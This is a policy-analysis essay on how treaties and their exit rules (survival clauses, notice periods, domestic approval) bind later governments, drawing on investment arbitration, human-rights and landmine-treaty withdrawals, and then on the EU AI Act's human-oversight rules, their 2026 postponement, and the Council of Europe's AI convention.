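Italy banned oil drilling close to its coast in 2010, exempted pending applications in 2012, and ended the exemption in December 2015. In August 2014, while the exemption still applied, the British company Rockhopper paid about €36 million for the companies that had applied to produce oil at Ombrina Mare, a field in the Adriatic. Italy's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect on 1 January 2016. Soon afterwards the government refused Rockhopper a production licence.

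Rockhopper sued in 2017, and the survival clause allowed the claim because the company had invested before Italy left the treaty. In August 2022 the tribunal found that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the investment. It awarded €184 million in damages and about €6.7 million for closing down a well, plus interest, according to *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*, a summary of the case. The damages were about five times what Rockhopper had paid for the investment, because the tribunal based them on the value of the oil the company could have produced.

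An ICSID committee annulled the whole award on 2 June 2025 because an arbitrator appointed by Rockhopper had not disclosed a decades-old criminal conviction in Italy and later acquittal, also decades old, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The committee did not decide that Italy had been right to refuse the licence, so Rockhopper could bring its claim again. It did so, and also collected €31 million from an insurance policy against annulment, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026).

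A state can end up owing more after an award against it is annulled. Another committee annulled an award of €128 million against Spain because an arbitrator appeared biased. The investors resubmitted their claim, and in 2025 a new tribunal awarded them €262 million (Mealey's, *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission*, 2025).

The survival clause worked as intended, because Italy still faced Rockhopper's claim after it left the treaty. But here the clause protected the 2012 exemption against people who wanted no drilling near the coast. An investment treaty protects whatever law investors relied on when they spent their money, and that may be the law a reformer wants to change.

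### Do the treaties attract investment?

If investors believe a treaty will make a government keep its word, they should invest more in countries that sign one. Brada and colleagues combined 2,107 estimates of this effect from 74 studies. Because the studies measured investment in different ways, Brada and colleagues converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely treaties and investment go together with the study's other factors held constant.

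The combined correlation was 0.032 for all agreements that protect investors, and 0.039 for bilateral investment treaties alone. About a quarter of such correlations in economics are below 0.07, a level that researchers class as very small. Bilateral treaties account for about 0.15 percent (0.039 squared) of the variation in investment that the other factors leave unexplained. The true effect may be smaller, because studies that found a positive effect were more likely to be published.

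Only about a tenth of the estimates came from tests with enough statistical power to reliably detect an effect this small, and Brada and colleagues accept that better methods might find a larger one. Treaties also differ in content, and grouping them together could hide the effects of the strong ones. Desbordes, in *A Granular Approach to the Effects of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, looked separately at treaties that let investors bring claims and found a large positive effect. An earlier review, IISD's *Assessing the Impacts of Investment Treaties*, concluded that the treaties probably bring a modest increase in some types of investment.

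The meta-analysis also casts some doubt on Büthe and Milner's finding that trade agreements substantially raise investment, since its combined estimates for trade agreements were no higher than those for investment treaties. A government that signs an investment treaty mainly to look credible may therefore gain little from it, while still exposing later governments to claims worth hundreds of millions.

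### Do pending claims deter other governments?

Critics argue that the treaties also deter governments from passing laws, an effect known as regulatory chill. This effect is hard to observe because there is no record of a law that nobody proposed. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, note that most of the evidence consists of anecdotes and case studies.

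Tobacco offers a better test because other countries were considering rules similar to those Philip Morris challenged, so researchers can check whether they held back. The company brought a claim against Uruguay in 2010 over its large health warnings and its limit of one version per cigarette brand, and against Australia in 2011 over plain packaging. *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (Moehlecke, 2020) studied whether disputes like these deter governments that are not being sued. *Information and risk*, a dissertation on the same question, used monthly records from 95 countries between 1973 and 2016 to compare how fast countries adopted the challenged anti-smoking policies and similar unchallenged ones.

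The challenged policies spread more slowly while the cases were pending. Interviews suggested that governments with little experience of arbitration were waiting for the outcome. Philip Morris lost both cases, in 2015 and 2016. Richer countries then went ahead with the policies, but developing countries did not. Moehlecke's article describes the challenge to state sovereignty as limited. *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2023) later cites that article as evidence that regulatory chill is limited even where one would most expect it.

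A tobacco company probably lobbies hardest against the same rules it sues over, so lobbying may have caused some of the delay. The interviews make it less likely that lobbying caused all of it. For a poor country, the delay seems to have continued after the lawsuits ended, even though the company had lost.

### Investors and voters

The legal scholar David Schneiderman argues that investment treaties work like a constitution that voters never adopted. They limit what future majorities can do, and foreign investors can enforce those limits while citizens cannot. In Spain, for example, a Spanish owner and a foreign owner of neighbouring solar farms suffered the same cuts, but only the foreign owner could go to an international tribunal. The political economist Stephen Gill calls the wider practice of moving economic policy out of the reach of ordinary politics "new constitutionalism".

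Defenders reply that the treaties leave a state free to change its laws as long as it compensates the investors it harms. Moehlecke and colleagues call this a "breach and pay" system. Spain never had to restore its 2007 payments, and Italy could keep its drilling ban. A constitutional court would have restricted voters more by striking down the same laws.

Governments sometimes abandon a regulation after an investor challenges it, even though no treaty requires them to. Moehlecke and colleagues examined 809 arbitrations filed between 1987 and 2017 and found 371 in which the investor had challenged a specific regulation. By 2018 the state had abandoned nearly 24 percent of those regulations, in twenty cases after winning the arbitration. They attribute this to governments wanting to keep companies that are important to the country's place in international supply chains. They found that a claim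 reduces the host country's supply-chain trade, particularly in the claimant's industry, but their evidence that this is why governments give in is mostly descriptive. Governments also drop regulations that nobody has challenged in arbitration, and without knowing how often, we can't say how many of these reversals the claims caused.

The freedom to breach and pay is also more useful to a rich state. Australia could afford to defend its packaging law and to lose, but a poor government facing a claim worth several percent of its yearly budget may have no real choice. Every kind of lock-in binds later voters, so the objection applies to all of them to some degree, but it is stronger here because so few people gain the right to enforce the promise. Yoon (2024), in *The many faces of sovereignty*, observes that many states have answered this criticism by reasserting their sovereignty, and doubts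 that sovereignty should be endorsed so readily.

### How states loosened the tie

South Africa began ending its investment treaties with European countries in 2012, after Italian investors challenged its law requiring mining companies to sell shares to black South Africans. It replaced them with a domestic statute that sends investors to its own courts. India lost a case to an Australian mining company in 2011 and later gave notice to end nearly 60 treaties. Its new model treaty makes investors spend five years in Indian courts before they can go to arbitration. By 2019 states had renegotiated or ended about 300 agreements, according to *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*. Moehlecke and Wellhausen (2022) expected a major shift towards state sovereignty. Survival clauses still protect many investments made before the treaties ended.

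EU members have cancelled even those clauses in treaties with each other. In 2004 Slovakia opened its health insurance market to private companies, and the Dutch insurer Achmea entered. After an election in 2006, a new government partly reversed the reform by forbidding insurers to distribute their profits. An external anchor is supposed to penalise such reversals, and in 2012 a tribunal ordered Slovakia to pay Achmea €22.1 million. But in March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the investment treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law, because it let a tribunal outside the EU's court system decide questions that could involve that law. In 2020, 23 member states agreed to end the investment treaties between them, along with their survival clauses.

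In 2021 the court extended its reasoning to claims between EU members and each other's investors under the Energy Charter Treaty. These rulings are the main reason creditors have had to pursue Spain in Washington and Canberra instead of Paris. The EU left the treaty on 28 June 2025, following several large members that thought it protected fossil fuels at the expense of climate policy. Spain's exit had taken effect that April, but Gómez and colleagues note that existing investments there remain protected until 2045. In practice, this protection now helps investors from outside the EU, such as Japanese ones, much more than EU investors.

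A survival clause binds a state that withdraws from a treaty on its own, but all the states that signed the treaty may be able to cancel the clause together, and the companies that relied on it have no vote. Governments that have all lost cases also share an interest in ending the commitment. This is less likely with a trade agreement, because exporters in each country want the other countries to keep their promises.

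### Reforms that need an investor

Achmea could claim compensation when Slovakia reversed its reform because the company's business depended on that reform. Companies that built solar farms in Spain could claim for the same reason. No company builds a business that depends in this way on an independent council choosing judges. When Poland's government took control of the council that chooses its judges, a foreign company could at most have claimed compensation for unfair treatment in its own court case, and the council would have remained under government control.

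A reformer can try to give foreign investors a stake in a reform, for example by selling them a state monopoly or offering them long contracts under the new law. The government's promise to investors has to be specific, because tribunals are reluctant to treat every change in general legislation as a breach. Even then, the reform may be protected only until the government and the investor agree on compensation.

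Rules that restrict what companies do are harder to protect through investment treaties. A foreign tobacco company would welcome the repeal of plain packaging, and a foreign AI developer would probably welcome the repeal of a rule that required a human to approve its system's decisions. Either might sue over the rule itself. The companies with a reason to defend such a rule are those that sell what it requires, such as a foreign manufacturer that built a plant to make pollution filters. Even they would need a promise from the state that the requirement would last.

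## Leaving the treaty: how exit rules limit an anchor

A government that leaves a treaty before repealing a reform avoids the penalty for breach, but it has to wait until its exit takes effect. Investment treaties lengthen that wait with survival clauses. Most other treaties have nothing similar, so how well they bind a later government depends largely on how quickly it can leave and whose approval it needs at home.

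### The rules of exit

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) surveyed a random sample of 142 agreements registered with the United Nations and found that 60 percent had an exit clause. Almost all the human-rights agreements had one, although these are the agreements a reformer would most like to be permanent. More than half of the security agreements had none. Most of the sampled agreements were between two states, so the figures are a weaker guide to large treaties such as the ones below.

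A state can usually leave a treaty by doing little more than sending a letter. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012), most exit clauses don't require a state to justify its decision. Some forbid exit for the first few years or allow it only at set intervals. A state that ignores such conditions remains a member and is responsible for any breach. Many agreements also expire automatically, as the USMCA may in 2036. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements sampled in *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) had an end date.

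The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for leaving a treaty that has no exit clause. Article 54 lets a state leave any treaty if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may leave without their consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who worked on the draft, wanted to list the treaties that states could leave, such as trade agreements and military alliances, and those they could not, such as peace and disarmament treaties. His colleagues could not agree on this, and states still argue about whether they may leave particular treaties.

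Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule is valid and when it applies (Huysmans and Crombez 2016, *Exit Clauses*). Hungary invoked the rule to try to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, arguing among other things that communism had since collapsed. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. A change of government after an ordinary election is a much smaller change, so it surely wouldn't qualify either.

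North Korea tested the default rules in 1997 when it announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which has no exit clause. The treaty's Human Rights Committee replied that states had deliberately left the clause out, since they had put one in a protocol they negotiated at the same time. It added that the rights belonged to the people living in a country and that a change of government could not take them away. The UN Secretary-General considered that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. North Korea submitted its next report to the committee in 2000.

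North Korea therefore remained bound on paper, which did little for its political prisoners. A government that can't leave can still break the treaty.

### Notice periods

The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it is leaving a treaty and the end of its membership. The state must keep its obligations until the period ends. Helfer reports that treaties most often require twelve or six months. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 environmental treaties signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34 percent required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, about 2 percent required more, and the rest set no period. In the earlier worked example, the government lost its reason to leave only when the wait reached three years, which very few of these treaties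 would impose.

| Treaty | Wait after giving notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul Convention on violence against women | Just over three months | None |
| Landmine ban | Six months | The state must explain its reasons, and cannot complete its exit during a war |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | One year | The state still has to answer for earlier conduct |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year | No notice in the first three years |
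| Protocol abolishing the death penalty | No exit clause | Article 56 applies |

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the three-year bar and the year's notice delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The country rejoined under his successor after only 107 days. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had long expired, so the country was out a year later.

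Leaving can also harm a state after the notice period ends. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* used records of all treaties registered with the UN and found that the remaining members of a treaty later ratified fewer agreements with a state that had left. A government that already plans to rely less on those partners will not lose much.

### Who decides at home

Domestic law determines whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without parliament's approval. South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The following February, the High Court ruled that the government should have got parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice.

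President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan decided alone to take Turkey out of the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that requires states to prevent violence against women and prosecute those who commit it. Turkey had been the first country to ratify the treaty, and its parliament had approved it in 2011 with no votes against. Erdoğan's decree was published on 20 March 2021, and membership ended on 1 July. His office said campaigners had used the convention to normalise homosexuality. Women's groups protested in several cities and challenged the decree, but the country's highest administrative court upheld it in 2022.

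After leaving the convention, Turkey kept its 2012 law on protecting women from violence, at least on the statute book. A later government could now repeal the law without breaching the convention.

A requirement to consult parliament protects a treaty only when the government might lose the vote. Hungary's parliament approved leaving the ICC in May 2025 because Viktor Orbán's party controlled it. Latvia's parliament voted in October 2025 to leave the Istanbul Convention, but the president sent the law back, thousands of people demonstrated in Riga, and deputies put off a second vote until after the election due in October 2026.

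### The Philippines and the death penalty

The 1987 constitution of the Philippines ended the death penalty but let Congress restore it for "heinous" crimes, and Congress did so in 1993. The country executed seven people before abolishing the penalty again in June 2006. That September it signed a protocol to the ICCPR that commits its members to abolition. A foreign ministry official quoted in *RP now banned from reintroducing death penalty after signing UN protocol* (2006) said the president could ratify the protocol without the Senate because it carried out a law Congress had already passed. The Philippines ratified it in November 2007.

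This protocol has no exit clause either. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Philippines*, the Human Rights Committee explains the omission by saying that people who have gained the protocol's protection should not lose it.

Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 after promising to bring executions back. On 7 March 2017 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 54 for a bill to restore them for drug crimes. Parliamentarians for Global Action (2017) cites media reports that the speaker had threatened to take committee posts from members who voted no. Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, who as president had signed the 2006 law abolishing the death penalty, voted no and lost her post as deputy speaker.

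The Senate had started hearings a month earlier. Senator Franklin Drilon asked how Congress could restore a punishment that the protocol forbade, and the justice department had no good answer, Fonbuena reported in *Gov't lawyer fails to defend death penalty bill in Senate*. Senator Leila de Lima cited Article 56 to argue that the country could not leave the protocol, according to the Senate of the Philippines. The Asia Pacific Forum reported that the Senate suspended work on the death penalty bills while officials studied the treaties.

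Death Penalty News (2017) then reported that the president's office was seeking a way out of the protocol. Fourteen of the 24 senators had backed a resolution stating that leaving any treaty required the Senate's agreement. The bill stalled, and Duterte left office in 2022 without restoring the death penalty.

The protocol shaped the Senate debate by giving opponents an argument that the government's own lawyers could not answer. It also delayed the bill early in Duterte's term, when he was at his most powerful. But the House faced the same protocol and passed the bill by four to one. House members depended on the speaker for their posts, whereas senators win nationwide elections for six-year terms and can more easily defy a president. Parliamentarians for Global Action attributes the bill's failure in 2017 to a lack of support among senators.

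Catholic bishops also campaigned against the bill, and exporters risked losing duty-free access to the EU. Since 2014 the EU had charged no duty on about 6,000 types of Philippine goods, on condition that the country applied 27 international conventions. The ICCPR was one of them, so the EU could have withdrawn those preferences if executions had resumed.

Events after 2019 are the best evidence that more than party politics was involved. Duterte's allies swept that year's Senate elections, and he asked Congress again for the death penalty in 2020, but the Senate still passed no bill. The protocol may have been one reason, but so may the pandemic, the bishops and the EU's trade preferences, and one country's experience isn't enough to separate their effects. The protocol probably gave more time to opponents who were already strong enough to use it.

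If a treaty that obstructs executions allows withdrawal, a state can leave it, as three Caribbean states did in the late 1990s. Helfer describes how Jamaica, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago each withdrew from at least one human-rights agreement after rulings made executions almost impossible in practice. Trinidad's withdrawal from the American Convention on Human Rights took effect on 26 May 1999, and it hanged nine men in early June. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its authority over what Trinidad had done before leaving, but it could not stop the hangings.

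### Five countries leave the landmine ban

The 1997 landmine treaty forbids its members to use, make or keep mines designed to be set off by a person. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it because the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown since the invasion of Ukraine. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Russia had never joined, so in a war these countries would have faced mines they could not use themselves.

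The three Baltic states gave notice together on 27 June and left on 27 December. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Politicians from nearly every party supported the decisions. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18, and Poland's lower house by 413 to 15.

A departing state must explain its reasons in full, but nobody has the power to reject them. The condition about war had more effect. A country can leave the treaty to prepare for a war, but a country already at war, even one that was invaded, cannot complete its exit until the war ends. Ukraine was already fighting, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several members disputed its right to do so.

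Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Its government argued that the ban's moral force would weaken if members left when they felt threatened. Countries facing the same danger therefore decided differently, although Norway's border with Russia is short and far from its main cities.

### Hungary's notice to the International Criminal Court

Most governments that have left the ICC, or tried to, wanted to avoid its judges. Burundi left in 2017 after the prosecutor began examining killings there. Duterte gave notice without asking the Senate in March 2018, a month after the prosecutor began looking into his war on drugs. The exit took effect a year later, but the court kept its authority over crimes committed while the Philippines was a member, and in March 2025 the next government arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. In July 2026 Venezuela, also under investigation, announced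 that it was leaving and called the court "geographically biased", as Euronews reported.

Orbán, who had a different motive, announced Hungary's exit from the International Criminal Court (ICC) in April 2025, during a visit by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under an ICC arrest warrant. Hungary was still obliged to arrest him but did not. ICC judges found Hungary in breach that July, but the finding carried no penalty.

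Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, so its membership would have ended on 2 June 2026. Péter Magyar took office on 9 May 2026, and his government ordered a bill to repeal the exit law, according to XpatLoop's *New Gov't Reversing Hungary's Withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026). Parliament passed the bill by 133 votes to 37, with five abstentions, DT Next reported. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can take back its notice at any time before it takes effect. Hungary did so on 29 May, four days before its membership would have ended, according to The African Mirror's *Hungary reverses ICC exit, avoiding historic break with international court* (2026).

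This would have been impossible with a six-month notice period like the landmine treaty's, because Hungary would have been out in December 2025, four months before the election. Similarly, the Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, gave notice in November 2016 and lost an election weeks later, and his successor cancelled the notice in February 2017. In both countries, the one-year wait gave voters a chance to change the government before the withdrawal took effect. In Burundi, the same president stayed in power and the withdrawal went ahead.

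### When governments leave

Exit is uncommon. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but these involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements, or 3.5 percent. The other agreements did not necessarily constrain governments, since a state can ignore a weak treaty without leaving it.

Several of the exits described here followed a rise in perceived danger, from Russia's army in Finland's case and from a prosecutor in Duterte's. Governments also found it easier to leave together, because a state that leaves with its neighbours has fewer partners left to offend. The Baltic states and Poland coordinated their decisions. Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia announced within a few weeks of each other that they would leave the ICC, and Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso jointly announced in September 2025 that they were leaving it too.

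Few people at home lost money or power from any of these exits. No Finnish industry depended on the landmine ban the way Mexican exporters depend on the USMCA. In Turkey, many women stood to lose, but the government relied more on the religious conservatives who wanted to leave the treaty.

These are well-known cases of exit, so they are a poor guide to how often governments in similar circumstances stay. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. Exits peaked during global changes such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War, which fits the idea that states leave when their circumstances change and other states are leaving too. States left security treaties, and treaties protecting people from physical abuse, less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, so the landmine and Philippine cases are somewhat unusual.

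### Does a harder exit put states off joining?

A reformer might want a treaty that nobody can leave, but some other governments may refuse to join on those terms. Even countries that wanted an anchor have insisted on a way out. Peacock and colleagues cite research by Huysmans showing that the countries about to join the EU in 2004 campaigned, with British and Danish support, for an exit clause to protect themselves against future EU policies they might dislike. The result was Article 50, which Britain later used to leave.

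*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* formally models a related trade-off. Governments are unsure what policies their country will want in future, which makes a commitment attractive now but may lead one of them to abandon it later. Because the depth of the commitment affects the chance of exit, the best agreement always stops short of full cooperation. It also never removes the possibility of exit.

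The evidence on who signs is less discouraging. Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign environmental treaties with notice periods of more than twelve months than those with exactly twelve. They had expected this because a country that cuts its pollution wants to know that the others won't suddenly stop cutting theirs. Koremenos and Nau likewise found longer notice periods in agreements that members would be tempted to break. But few environmental treaties have long notice periods, so the finding by Peacock and colleagues is based on a handful of agreements, which may have attracted members for other reasons.

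The same reasoning applies less well to a reform whose benefits are mainly domestic. Portugal's promise not to leave the protocol doesn't make Filipinos any safer from execution. Governments deciding whether to join such a treaty will think mainly about their own freedom, and the lack of an exit may put them off more. More than 170 states have joined the ICCPR even though they can't leave it, but that may be because breaking it has so few consequences for them.

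A long notice period may be easier to negotiate than a ban on leaving, since it doesn't restrict a government until that government wants to leave. But the notice period would have to last a full parliamentary term, usually four or five years, to guarantee an election before the exit takes effect.

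## International rules that already bear on human oversight of AI

Few international commitments on AI are strong enough yet for their exit rules to matter. In December 2026 the only detailed commitments in force were EU laws. The Council of Europe's AI treaty had not taken effect, governments were still arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and most other commitments were declarations. Some trade commitments limit what a government may demand of foreign AI companies.

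### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most of these systems help make decisions in areas such as hiring, school admission, credit, policing or asylum. Others are safety parts in products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The company must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with enough training and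 authority.

These rules mostly concern whether a person could step in. A bank could let a high-risk system reject thousands of loan applications without anyone reviewing each one, as long as someone could monitor the system and overrule it. Article 14 requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override. A preamble guides courts but creates no legal duty.

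Two other EU limits on automation already apply. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of their personality or characteristics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions exist, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand that a human reconsider it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the right covers credit scores if lenders rely heavily on them. The bank in the example would therefore have to offer rejected customers a human review.

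Large areas remain outside these rules. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI agent that books travel or writes software also falls outside Article 14, unless its maker intends it for one of the listed high-risk uses.

### Why a member state can't repeal it, or easily exceed it

An EU regulation applies in every member state without a national law to carry it out, so a national parliament has nothing to repeal. If parliament passed a conflicting statute, the country's courts would have to set it aside, and the Commission could start an infringement procedure. The country could free itself from the Act only by leaving the EU, which normally takes two years and would do the country far more harm than a dispute over AI could justify.

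A government could still backslide in practice by leaving its AI regulator without staff, because national authorities do most of the enforcement. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules. Amendments adopted in 2026 make this kind of backsliding harder for some systems. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both. It can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate.

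According to its preamble, the EU AI Act also prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI unless it explicitly authorises the restriction. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, calls the Act "both a floor and a ceiling" for providers, the companies that develop AI systems. A country that found Article 14 too weak could not require developers to add an approval step to every system they sold there. A developer could challenge such a rule in the country's own courts.

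*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026) argues that this is probably the Act's main effect. The Act occupies almost the whole field of AI policy but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of AI systems. If that is right, a country may be unable to require human oversight even for systems that the Act leaves unregulated. The Court of Justice will have to decide how far the ban on national rules reaches, and Gill-Pedro accepts that predicting its approach involves some speculation.

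The Act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than its own. Gill-Pedro argues that public authorities may also refuse to use a system, or examine its effects on fundamental rights more thoroughly than the Act requires. The argument relies on a 1993 judgment in which the Court of Justice distinguished rules about what a product must be like from rules about how shops may sell it. Forcing a company to redesign its system obstructs trade between member states, but a ministry that decides not to use the system leaves the company free to sell it to others.

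An Italian law of September 2025 reserves judicial decisions for judges and leaves medical decisions to doctors, who may use AI only as an aid. These limits are in an ordinary statute and the AI Act does not require them, so a later Italian parliament could repeal them without breaching the Act.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable

Article 14 and the other high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. Companies expected to learn how to comply from technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Several governments had also been slow to set up their national authorities.

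The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text it had agreed with the Council on 16 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year late.

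The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but the delay will have effects after 2028 because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Its maker can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems, though many will probably lose the exemption when their makers update them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

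The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the oversight duty for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, though Parliament or the Council can block such a decision. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. How it drafts them will determine whether people have as much control over AI-driven machines as Article 14 would have given them. In other respects the Omnibus made the Act stricter. For example, from 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

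Digital-rights groups had opposed the Commission's package as a retreat from existing protections. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". If the companies that must comply agree, they have until December 2027 to ask for further changes.

The Commission, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments postponed Article 14 in less than eight months, which no member state could have done alone. Because Article 14 is EU law, someone defending human oversight in Denmark now has less to fear from the next Danish election and more from a change in the balance of parties across Europe. It takes more people to weaken an EU law than a national one, but a company that persuades them gets the change in 27 countries at once. A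 government that wanted to keep the original date could be outvoted, and it would have had trouble imposing the same duties on developers itself. The Repubblika ruling would not have helped such a government, because its ban on regression binds the member states and not the EU's own lawmakers.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed.

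The convention's oversight duty is much less exact than Article 14 of the AI Act. Each party must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that suit the context and the risks. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have effective procedural safeguards, and governments must consider whether to ban or pause certain uses. The convention doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a system. A government could replace a strict oversight law with a loose one and plausibly claim its oversight was still adequate. But unlike the AI Act, the convention lets its members go beyond its requirements.

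Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, explains that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU, which counts towards the five but is not a Council of Europe member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, but no other ratification. The convention takes effect a little over three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not have been in force in December even if four more countries had ratified it the next day. No EU member state has signed separately, so the three ratifications needed from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Britain or Ukraine.

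The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures. The EU declared that it would carry out this part through the AI Act. Two months later it postponed the Act's high-risk rules, and with them one of its main ways of applying the convention to companies. In theory the convention could stop the EU from weakening the AI Act much further, but it would be hard to prove that a particular cut had made oversight inadequate. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security.

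Nobody can fine a country for breaking the AI convention, which has no court or complaints procedure of its own. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. The Strasbourg court sometimes interprets the European Convention on Human Rights in the light of other Council of Europe treaties, so the AI convention may eventually influence judgments that bind governments. A country can withdraw from the AI convention on the same short notice as from the Istanbul Convention, so a government that gave notice in mid-January would be out on 1 May.

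### What candidate countries have adopted

Seven EU candidates have signed the convention: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe. Serbia and Turkey had not signed by late October. Until they ratify the treaty, the seven signatories have to do little more than refrain from defeating its purpose. Georgia signed the same year its government put EU accession on hold, which suggests that signing commits a government to little.

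The AI Act will bind candidates much more firmly, but only once they join. It is part of the acquis, so they must prepare to apply it, and it will take effect on the day of accession without a vote in their parliaments. Until then, any AI law they pass is an ordinary statute. In 2023, Ukraine planned to start with voluntary tools for companies and adopt a law modelled on the AI Act later. The Omnibus also gives candidates a reason to wait, because the Commission can hardly insist that they enforce Article 14 before the EU does.

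### The failure to start talks on an autonomous-weapons treaty

Neither the AI Act nor the convention covers weapons that choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers.

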